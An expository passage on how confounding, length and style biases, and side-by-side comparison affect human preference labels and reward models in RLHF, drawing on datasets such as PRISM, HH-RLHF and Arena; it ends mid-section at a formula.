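In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had people from many countries write prompts on subjects of their choice and rate replies from 21 models. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, gender and region predicted who raised each one. About 11% of these links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. The groups still overlapped a great deal in what they asked about, and most clusters of similar prompts came from a mix of groups.

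Even this partial sorting makes comparisons between groups hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues imagine that men ask more questions about aliens than women do and that GPT-4 answers them poorly. Men would then rate GPT-4 lower than women would, even if both groups would rate any given reply identically.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. Let $C$ be the rater's aim, $X$ the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ the two responses, $R$ and $R'$ the value the rater places on each, and $L$ the label. The arrows are

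$$C \to X, \qquad X \to (Y, Y'), \qquad (C, X, Y, Y') \to (R, R') \to L.$$

The aim is a confounder because it affects both how much the rater values each response and which prompt the rater writes, and therefore which responses the rater sees. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about specialist topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on these labels could learn that jargon suits specialist medical questions in general, and then score jargon-filled answers higher when a worried patient asks such a question.

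A small example shows how a reward model can learn to infer the aim from the prompt. Suppose half the raters want helpful answers and choose a full answer over a cautious one 90% of the time, whatever the prompt. The other half want to avoid harm and choose the full answer only 10% of the time, again whatever the prompt. Helpfulness raters tend to write everyday prompts, and harm-avoidance raters tend to write risky-sounding ones. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a prompt is of the type that goes with its rater's aim. (This is a probability, unlike the correlation $\rho$ used earlier for pairs of grades.)

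| $\rho$ | Full answer wins on everyday prompts | Full answer wins on risky-sounding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

If $\rho$ is 1, a reward model given only the text will learn to favour full answers on everyday prompts and cautious answers on risky-sounding ones, even though no rater's preference in this example depends on the prompt. Suppose a nurse who wants a helpful answer asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller for a child. Because the prompt sounds risky, the model predicts that the nurse will prefer the cautious answer 90% of the time, when the correct figure is 10%.

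In this example, the two answers in every pair share a prompt, but this does not cancel the effect of the rater's aim, because the aim changes which answer is better. Raters with different aims label different prompts, so aim and prompt are confounded across pairs.

When $\rho$ is 0.5, raters with either aim are equally likely to label either type of prompt, so a model can't infer a rater's aim from the type of prompt. Below 0.5, aim and prompt type are confounded again, but in reverse, with harm-avoidance raters mostly labelling everyday prompts.

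A developer who wants cautious answers to risky-sounding prompts might be content with the first row of the table. In that case, the developer has set a policy by choosing which raters label which prompts. It would be safer to set that policy openly than to treat the result as something people prefer.

### What happens as the link gets stronger

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset resembles the first row. Raters judged one set of its comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the two sets contain different kinds of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

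They also trained a model to give each response a range of possible scores, which is wide when the labels conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of that range instead of the middle cut the preference for harmful responses from 32% to 13%, and the model remained just as accurate about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of the dataset, in which synthetic labels show how each pair would fare under the other aim. This let them create training sets with values of $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1. They compared three reward models, all of which were told the rater's aim:

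- The base model receives the aim as an extra input alongside the text.
- The multihead model builds one summary of the text and passes it to a separate scoring component for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a component that tries to guess the aim from the summary, and training pushes the summary to make that guess difficult.

They tested the models on usual cases, where the prompt type matches the aim, and on crossed cases, where it does not.

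| $\rho$ in training | Base, crossed cases | Multihead, crossed cases | Adversarial, crossed cases | Adversarial, usual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

As $\rho$ rises to 1, accuracy on crossed cases falls almost to chance, while the adversarial model's accuracy on usual cases rises slightly. A developer who used self-written prompts for both training and test data would see mostly usual cases in both, so test scores would improve even as accuracy on crossed cases fell.

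The adversarial design helps when the data include some crossed cases. At $\rho = 1$ there are none, and it does no better than the simpler models. Giving a model the rater's aim doesn't help much either if the data include no choices by raters with that aim on the other type of prompt.

### Assigning prompts and recording aims

The most direct remedy is to assign prompts to raters at random. Over many labels, raters with different aims then see the same mix of prompts, even if nobody thought to ask about those aims. In the causal graph, this removes the arrow from $C$ to $X$.

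The rater's aim still affects their judgement. In the last row of the small example, the prompts are effectively random and the full answer wins exactly half the time, which matches neither kind of rater. To recover the 90% and the 10%, the developer also has to record each rater's aim, or at least collect information that helps infer it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or using their background and past conversations.

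Another option is to have the same pair judged under several aims. Several people can each apply their own standard, or one person can judge the pair once for helpfulness and once for safety. Because the prompt and both responses are identical, a consistent difference between the labels must come from the aim or the rater. *CoVal* has many participants per prompt, and the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found a natural version of this design, in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists. Differences in participants' preferences persisted within groups of identical prompts like this one.

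Assigned prompts make it harder for raters to judge whether an answer is useful. Someone who asks about their own pension knows how much they have saved and what worries them, and can tell whether an answer helped. A 25-year-old who is randomly assigned the same question has to guess, and may judge each answer by how polished it looks. Malaviya and colleagues asked raters to judge on behalf of someone else, which supplies some of the missing facts but doesn't make the rater care about the result. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own subjects to allow this diversity and freedom, and accepted that it would complicate controlled experiments.

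One compromise is to let raters decline prompts, as in *JudgmentBench*, where lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise. But this brings back some self-selection, since people with different aims may skip different prompts.

A developer may not have to assign every pair to a rater at random. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results, reducing $\rho$ from 1 to 0.9 gave the adversarial model about half the improvement on crossed cases that it got from reducing $\rho$ to 0.5, and reducing it to 0.8 gave about three-quarters. The base model got only about a fifth of its improvement at 0.9, so the effect depends on the model, and the experiment had just two aims, both known. Still, a developer could let raters write most of their prompts, ask them what they wanted from each answer, and send a minority of the pairs to other raters chosen at random.

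## Length, style and other differences that remain inside a matched pair

The two answers in a pair will still differ in many ways even if a developer assigns prompts at random, records what each rater wants and randomizes the order of the answers. One answer may be longer, use more bullet points, sound more confident or agree more readily with the user, and any of these differences can sway a rater. Unlike Fisher, who could randomize which plant got the sunny side of a pot, a developer can't randomize which of two finished answers is longer, because each answer's length comes with its other features.

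Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), examined about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The longer response was preferred around 60% of the time, so a program could match that share of the labels by always picking the longer response, without reading the text. The preference for longer responses could mean that raters like long answers, or that good answers tend to need more words.

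### Features that go with winning

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for such differences without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a small neural network to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. They used a language model to name each feature from example pairs, with names such as "uses emojis".

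They then used logistic regression to predict the labels from each feature and the difference in word count, so the effects below are for responses of equal length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might have outweighed everything else.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
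| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Confidence helps in two of these datasets and hurts in PRISM, whose participants often discussed religion, abortion and other contentious topics. The evidence on agreeing with the user is less direct. A critical stance that dwells on harms does well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment, but a critical response does not always disagree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested agreement directly on HH-RLHF and found that responses matching the user's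 beliefs were somewhat more likely to win when other features were equal.

All these figures are correlations and can mislead, as the one for sustainability shows. The responses often raised sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it, and raters probably disliked the irrelevance. For example, one response recommended thrift shops to a user who wanted ideas for a formal outfit. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it.

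The result for refusals on Arena has a more worrying explanation. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had usually refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the Arena votes picked the right response on only 8.9% of a set of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. After they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. The same change moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on an Arena-style rating scale, enough to turn an even match into a 57% win rate. Swapping the labels overrules the visitors' preferences, so it doesn't make the labels a better measure of them.

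The features also depend on where the responses came from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction about starting conversations, but PRISM's replies, which came from many models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four replies with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

### Changing one thing at a time

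The most direct remedy is to change only one thing in an answer and have raters compare the two versions. A developer could correct the tax rule in the four-paragraph pension answer and change nothing else. If raters prefer the corrected version, its length and tone can't be the reason. Or the developer could add 200 words that contain no new information, to test whether raters prefer a longer answer for its length alone.

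*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses edited pairs to train reward models. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and the method creates pairs that differ in one of them. It also adds pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features in advance. However, the method relies on the language model to identify what should matter. If its list omits tact, the tie pairs may train the reward model to ignore tact.

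Edited pairs can also test a scoring method. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 preferred responses, keeping the facts but changing the style. Their score, which measures how closely a response follows its prompt, was higher for the original than for the rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was higher for the preferred response than for the one raters had rejected barely more than half the time. The score is therefore sensitive to something the rewriting changed, but it barely predicts which response people liked.

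When a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, it also introduces phrases and sentence patterns typical of its own writing. The original and the rewrite therefore differ in more than the attribute under study, and a preference between them may not reflect the change the researchers intended. Lu and colleagues describe a method called RATE, which addresses this by rewriting twice. To study length, for instance, a model would shorten a long answer and then lengthen the short version again. The method compares the two rewrites with each other because both carry the traces of rewriting.

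### Subtracting the effect of length

A developer who already has the labels can estimate how much length contributes and subtract it. Suppose the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another are

$$0.8 \times (\text{difference in quality}) + 0.5 \times (\text{difference in length, in hundreds of words}).$$

A response that is worse by 1 and longer by 200 words has log-odds of −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2, so it wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, its log-odds would be −0.8 and it would win 31% of the time.

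Arena introduced a correction of this kind, called style control, in 2024. It adds the differences between the two answers in length and number of headings, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley-Terry model, and estimates their effects together with the chatbots' scores. A chatbot's adjusted score estimates how it would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect of the four, and GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini ranked lower after the correction.

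AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, has a similar correction for length. Liu and colleagues used it to test the answers that two reward models each picked as the best of 64. The answers picked by an ordinary reward model averaged 2,992 characters and won 57.6% of comparisons before the correction and 40.5% after it. Those picked by their modified reward model averaged 1,770 characters and won 63.0% before the correction and 62.8% after it.

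The effects of quality and length can be estimated separately only if the two don't always change together in the data. Suppose every response that is better by 1 is also longer by 100 words, and its log-odds of winning are 1.3. Nobody can tell whether 0.8 of that comes from quality and 0.5 from length, or all of it from quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out a similar problem with tone. If questions about work nearly always get formal answers, the labels can't show how raters would react to an informal one.

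Even with plenty of variation, a single coefficient for length may be wrong for every kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best length differs between summaries and creative writing. If an extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds for a travel plan and subtracts 0.5 for a simple factual question, and the two are equally common, the average effect is about zero. The correction would then do almost nothing, although length affects the labels for both kinds of prompt.

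Raters also differ in which style they prefer. Community Alignment raters generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Subtracting the average effect of lists from everyone's labels would shift that minority's results in the wrong direction.

Covariates also correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. Words and headings are easy to count, but none of Arena's four style measures would detect the "prefix bias" Lambert mentions, in which the beginning of a response has a disproportionate effect on the choice.

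### Predicting labels from the responses alone

To look for shortcuts without listing them, a developer can train a program to predict the labels from the two responses alone, then check how much the predictions improve when the program is also given the prompt. If they hardly improve, a reward model could fit most of the predictable part of the labels without learning what makes an answer suit its question.

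Movva and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers based on embeddings predict human preferences better when given the prompt as well as the responses. The average AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.717 with the responses alone and 0.722 with the prompt added. Letting the classifier combine features of the prompt and response raised it only to 0.726.

| Dataset | Simple classifier, responses only | Fine-tuned reward model |
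|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.647 | 0.789 |

On Arena, a simple classifier that never saw the prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned reward model, but on HH-RLHF the reward model did much better. Access to the prompt explains at most part of that gap, because the reward model is also far more powerful, and giving the simple classifier the prompt in its most useful form raised its AUC on HH-RLHF only to 0.674.

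A high score without the prompt doesn't show that raters ignored the question. Many responses reveal what the user asked. As Movva and colleagues point out, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" states the destination and the budget. Some faults, such as contradicting oneself or stopping mid-sentence, make a response worse under almost any prompt. The researchers had removed questions with correct answers, so their test left out many of the cases where the prompt matters most.

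Mao, Xu and colleagues (*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, 2025) tested a trained reward model instead of the labels. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets and replaced the prompt with other prompts chosen at random. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value. If the model had learned to judge how well a response answers its prompt, most of the gap should have disappeared, because neither response answered the new prompt.

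Mao and colleagues then split the gap for each pair into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Let $\Delta r(x)$ be the gap in score between the two responses under prompt $x$. The prompt-free part is the number $\Delta_0$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two responses. Once $\Delta_0$ is removed, the model rates the two responses equally when it isn't given the prompt.

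Suppose two prompts have equal weight, and the gap between two answers is 3 under the first and 1 under the second. The prompt-free part is their average, 2, and the prompt-related part is 1 under the first prompt and −1 under the second. For the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney", the gap might be 3 when the question is about Australia's capital and −3 when it is about Australia's largest city. The prompt-free part is then zero, and the whole gap is prompt-related.

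During training, their method updates the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and puts the others back for later. They report better results on standard tests. But the split becomes less meaningful when responses are very specific. If only one prompt could plausibly have led to a pair, that prompt gets nearly all the weight, and the formula treats almost the whole gap as prompt-free. The gap between two detailed answers about one person's pension could then look like pure bias, even if the model had scored both perfectly.

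### Adding responses written for other prompts

Liu and colleagues use responses to other prompts to make shortcuts stop working. For each prompt in the dataset, they borrow the preferred and rejected responses from two other prompts chosen at random. They then add two kinds of pair:

- A response written for this prompt beats any borrowed response, which gives eight new pairs.
- Two borrowed responses tie, which gives six more.

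Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The method ranks "Canberra" above a four-paragraph answer about pensions borrowed from another prompt, although the pension answer is longer and more polished. Two borrowed answers tie even if only one has bullet points. Across the dataset, borrowed responses are about as long as the ones they lose to, so length predicts the winner much less well. No rater sees these pairs. Unlike cross-prompt comparisons, the method evaluates both responses against one prompt.

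Most of the added pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much, so Liu and colleagues scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original labelled pairs, these made 2.4 million training pairs.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
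| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The gain on difficult chat was large, but accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and programming, so there was less to gain. The ties seem to contribute little. A language model trained with the method had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% with the ties and 51.7% without them, and the version without them scored slightly higher on another test.

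In another experiment, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase at random to new responses and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained with the added pairs picked responses with the phrase less often.

The added pairs do not rule out every shortcut. A reward model could give 0 to any off-topic response, and 10 plus a point for every 100 words to any on-topic one. It would get all the added pairs right, because the relevant response would always score higher and two irrelevant ones would always tie, but it would still pick the longer of two relevant responses. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their method removes the effect of features such as length, but the proof doesn't seem to cover a model that rewards length only in relevant responses. In practice,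 language models trained with the method wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, so their reward model had evidently not learned this rule.

Lu and colleagues built on this work by measuring relevance directly. They trained a program to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response, and used the error as a score, where lower is better. Each training prompt had four responses from different sources, since they reasoned that whatever the four shared probably came from the prompt. This worked better than using four times as many prompts with one response each.

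The reward model's loss for a pair then becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big([r_c - r_r] + k\,[s_c - s_r]\big),$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are their reconstruction errors, and $k$ sets how much the errors matter. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1 point. The ordinary loss is 0.31. If the chosen response also reflects its prompt better and the second term is −0.5, the loss rises to 0.47 and the reward model learns more from the pair. If the second term is +0.5, the loss falls to 0.20 and it learns less. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

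A response can make its prompt easy to reconstruct and still be wrong, as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" does. Refusals cause the opposite problem, because it is much harder to infer a dangerous request from "I can't help with that" than from a dangerous answer. Lu and colleagues switch off the second term when the chosen response looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

### Asking raters for reasons

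A simpler way to find out what drove a choice is to ask the rater. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. In every pair of clips, one box is large and red and the other is small and blue. The rater always prefers the large red one, so a reward model can fit the labels using colour alone, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. The rater can remove this ambiguity by adding the reason "because it picks up the large box".

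Their method turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers the model uses to describe clips. It splits each clip's description into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training then requires the first part to explain the preference. In one version, training also pushes the two clips' scores on the second part to be equal.

In a simplified picture, the description of each box has one number for size and one for redness. The large red box is (1, 1) and the small blue one is (0, 0). A model that splits the credit equally between size and redness will give a large blue box, (1, 0), the same score as a small red one, (0, 1). If the reason points along (1, 0), only size gets credit, and the large blue box scores higher. A real model has to learn which of its numbers correspond to size, so it separates size from redness less cleanly.

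Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot tasks, including one where they swapped the colours after training. They report reward accuracy up to 1.5 times that of other methods under such changes, and up to twice the performance on new tasks.

In an earlier method, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng and colleagues, 2024), people said which features mattered to them. If someone says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape, for example, a learner can infer that they probably don't care about its weight. This method requires a list of features agreed in advance, while Hwang and colleagues accept reasons in ordinary language.

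Raters' stated reasons are less reliable when they don't know why they chose something. A rater swayed by length is unlikely to write "because it is longer" and more likely to write "because it is more thorough", whether or not it is. As with the criteria in *CoVal*, raters may also think of a reason only after they have chosen. The version that makes everything else equal also fails if a rater had two reasons and gave only one.

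Movva and colleagues compared raters' explanations in Community Alignment with the features their method had found in the responses. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair. The explanation did so in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The explanations are therefore related to how the responses differ, but a rater can describe a real difference that did not influence the choice.

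### When length belongs to the answer

All these methods for removing the effect of length face the same objection, that the extra words may contain something the user needs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) describes length as an almost inevitable bias because people usually prefer detailed, comprehensive answers, which take more words. If so, much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for detail.

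Removing the effect of length could then be overmatching, much like equalising speed in a code editor. Suppose epidemiologists want to know whether salty food causes strokes, and they match each stroke patient with a healthy person who has the same blood pressure. Salt causes strokes largely by raising blood pressure, so matching on blood pressure, or adjusting for it statistically, hides most of the harm. If thorough answers win by including more, adjusting for length hides the effect of thoroughness in the same way.

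In the earlier example, the response that was worse by 1 and longer by 200 words won 55% of the time. Without the length term, it would win 31% of the time. The fairer figure depends on what the extra 200 words contain.

| The extra 200 words | Fairer figure |
|---|---|
| Repetition that raters mistake for effort | 31% |
| A calculation the user needs, which the measure of quality left out | 55% |

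The labels and the coefficients could be identical in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart. One source is the experiment with 200 words of padding. If padding wins as many votes as the original extra words did, the votes were probably for length. Another is a measure of quality that already gives credit for thoroughness, perhaps from experts with plenty of time. Any effect of length that remains after accounting for it is more likely to be a bias. Arena has no such measure, so if a chatbot is more thorough than its rivals, style control may attribute part of that advantage to length.

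Edited pairs do not fully solve the problem either, because raters draw conclusions from what they see. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied surveys that describe an imaginary country and change one detail, such as whether it is a democracy. Changing that detail also changed what people assumed about other features of the country, so a difference in their answers can't safely be attributed to democracy alone. Such experiments need information equivalence, the paper's term for the condition that changing one attribute does not change people's beliefs about the others.

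Preference labels can fail this condition in the same way. A rater who can't check a tax rule may take a long explanation as a sign that someone looked it up. Padding the answer then raises the rater's estimate of its accuracy without making it more accurate. Lambert suggests that long answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Judging accuracy by length is reasonable if longer answers are more accurate on the whole, but not once a language model has learned to add words for their own sake.

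A developer can keep raters from assuming that a longer answer is more accurate by telling them that an expert has checked both answers and found no errors. If raters still prefer the longer answer, assumptions about accuracy are not the main reason. But this only addresses the beliefs the developer thinks to mention, and raters might still take length as a sign of politeness or effort.

Adjusting for a feature makes the most sense when the feature has no value in the intended use. Bold type is useless in a voice assistant, so a developer who collects labels from people reading on a screen has good reason to remove its effect. The same reasoning applies to openers like "Sure, here is the response:", which are no help to the user. Adjusting for style makes less sense in a ranking of which chatbots people enjoy using. Lambert argues that style is part of what readers value, and attributes the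 high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to their being more succinct and clever than other models of their time.

Training a language model calls for more caution than ranking finished ones, because training can push a feature far beyond anything raters saw. With the coefficients in the example, 1,000 words of filler add 5 points to a response's score, as much as raising its quality by more than 6, an exchange no rater would accept. A developer who thinks some extra length is useful could reward length only within the range that raters compared, instead of removing its effect entirely.

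When an evaluator can't tell how much the extra words improve an answer, it is safest to publish the results with and without the adjustment. In the example, readers would see both 55% and 31%, and could read some of the longer answers themselves.

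## How seeing two outputs side by side changes the judgement

Comparing two outputs can change what raters notice and how much it matters to them. A rater may give little weight to a fault that both outputs share, and more weight to a strength that only one has. The algebra of matched pairs leaves out this effect because it assumes that a rater already has a score for each output and only reports which is higher.

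### Shared features drop out

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by weighing what two things share against what is unique to each, and that how much each counts depends on the question. *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) describes one of his experiments. In one group, 67% of participants said that East and West Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while in another group, asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys.

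Both answers can make sense if participants knew more about the Germanys than about Ceylon and Nepal. Suppose they could think of 6 shared features and 5 differences for the Germanys, but only 2 of each for Ceylon and Nepal. Someone judging similarity might add 1 point for each shared feature and subtract half a point for each difference, which gives 3.5 for the Germanys and 1 for the other pair. Someone judging difference might add 1 point for each difference and subtract half a point for each shared feature, which gives 2 for the Germanys and 1 for the other pair, so the Germanys score higher on both questions.

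Choosing between two options is like judging how they differ, because a feature they share doesn't help anyone decide. Houston, Sherman and Baker showed in 1989 that order also matters. Hodges explains in *Reasons for the Referent* that studies of this kind use options that share good features and have unique bad ones, or the reverse. The second option's unique features have a disproportionate influence, so people tend to favour the second option when the unique features are good and the first when they are bad.

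This could be one more reason for the slight lead of second responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 comparisons.

Unique features also affect whether people choose at all. Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, found that people were more willing to choose when the options had unique good features and shared bad ones than when they had unique bad features and shared good ones. On a site where voting is optional, visitors might similarly skip more pairs when each answer has its own flaw.

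### When both answers contain the same error

Suppose two answers about the pension contain the same error, that a lump sum is tax-free. Clarity adds 2 to answer A's score and 1 to answer B's, and the error subtracts 3 from each, so the scores are −1 and −2 and A wins 73% of the time. If both answers had the tax rule right, the scores would be 2 and 1, and A would still win 73% of the time. A developer therefore can't detect the error from preference labels on this pair, however many they collect.

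Suppose answer C gets the rule right but is hard to follow, so it scores 0. C is better than A, and people comparing the two would tend to prefer it. But if every answer in the dataset contains the error, a reward model may learn only that clarity is good, and so rank A above C.

Two answers are most likely to share an error when the model makes that error nearly every time. If a model makes an error with probability $p$ and the developer samples two independent answers, exactly one of them contains the error with probability $2p(1-p)$.

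| How often the model makes the error | Pairs in which only one answer has it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

Pairs sampled from one model provide the least information about its most persistent faults. Adding answers from a model without those faults would help, although the two models will also differ in style.

The calculation assumes that the rater notices the error and subtracts 3 from both scores. The rater may not notice it, because the two answers agree, and might take the agreement as a sign that the rule is right. If one answer said instead that only a quarter of the lump sum is tax-free, the rater would know that at least one answer was wrong and could look up the rule. Seeing two answers together makes it easier to catch an error that appears in only one of them, but not an error they share.

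Developers who test automatic judges only on pairs of responses can miss shared faults. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that language models' scores for single responses shifted considerably with the language of the response, while their accuracy at picking the better of two responses stayed high.

### Judging one answer or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and the rest saw only one.

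Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was like new and $20 if it was torn. Those who saw both offered more for the torn one. The difference between $24 and $20 could be due to chance, but the reversal was highly significant.

Hsee thinks this happens because few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing another dictionary with twice as many entries gives people a way to judge the number. Psychologists call judging options together joint evaluation, and judging them one at a time separate evaluation. A review by Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and a fourth colleague describes similar reversals in many studies.

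Telling people what range to expect can have the same effect as showing them a second option. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced one or both of two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Students who saw only one player offered more if it was the 20-disc one, while those who saw both tended to offer more for the one with less distortion. When Hsee told students that most players have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion, they offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw one or both.

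In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more than others valued a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, a rater who sees one answer about pensions at a time might score a short, flawless answer higher than a longer one with more useful facts and one small slip, but choose the longer one when they appear together.

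Seeing a second answer is likely to make raters give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as completeness, and to factual errors on points where the answers disagree. It may also make them give more weight to length, because a 400-word answer looks longer next to a 100-word one than it does alone. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no sign that people preferred longer responses, but they limited responses to 128 tokens, which left little room for such a preference to appear.

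Bansal and colleagues had people rate single answers from an early chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately had people compare pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the ratings into choices, which disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. In cases they examined, people rated denser answers higher but preferred the more accurate answer in a direct comparison, as Hsee's explanation predicts if errors are hard to spot when an answer is read alone.

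The 58% overstates the effect of seeing two answers together. This is partly because people gave many answers the top rating of 7, which produced many ties when ratings were converted into choices. People also disagreed with each other when doing the same task. One person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie on only one side counted as half a match.

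The evaluation method also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared answers directly, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

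### Ratings and choices on the same screen

Ratings and choices agree much better in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues had raters score each response for helpfulness and other qualities, then choose between the two. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This doesn't contradict Hsee, because raters could see both responses while scoring each one.

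When two responses had the same helpfulness score, 45.5% of the comparisons still ended with a preference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices capture finer differences than ratings. But some of these preferences may be due to chance, because raters could not call a tie and the researchers kept only the three scores that agreed most.

Suppose raters who see no difference toss a coin between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". At least three of them would agree 25% of the time with three raters, 62.5% of the time with four, and always with five. Each comparison had three to five raters, so we can't tell from the 45.5% alone how many of these preferences were real.

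Reward models trained on the data offer better evidence that ratings and preferences each add something. On RewardBench, a standard test, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7. The gain is small, but it suggests that the preferences contained some information the ratings lacked.

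### Similar answers are easier to compare

It is easier to tell which of two squares is larger than to compare a square with a triangle of nearly the same area. Tversky and Russo made the general point in 1969 that, for a given difference in value, similar options are easier to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this into a formula for the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$:

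$$P(x \succ y) = G\!\left(\frac{v_x - v_y}{d(x, y)}\right).$$

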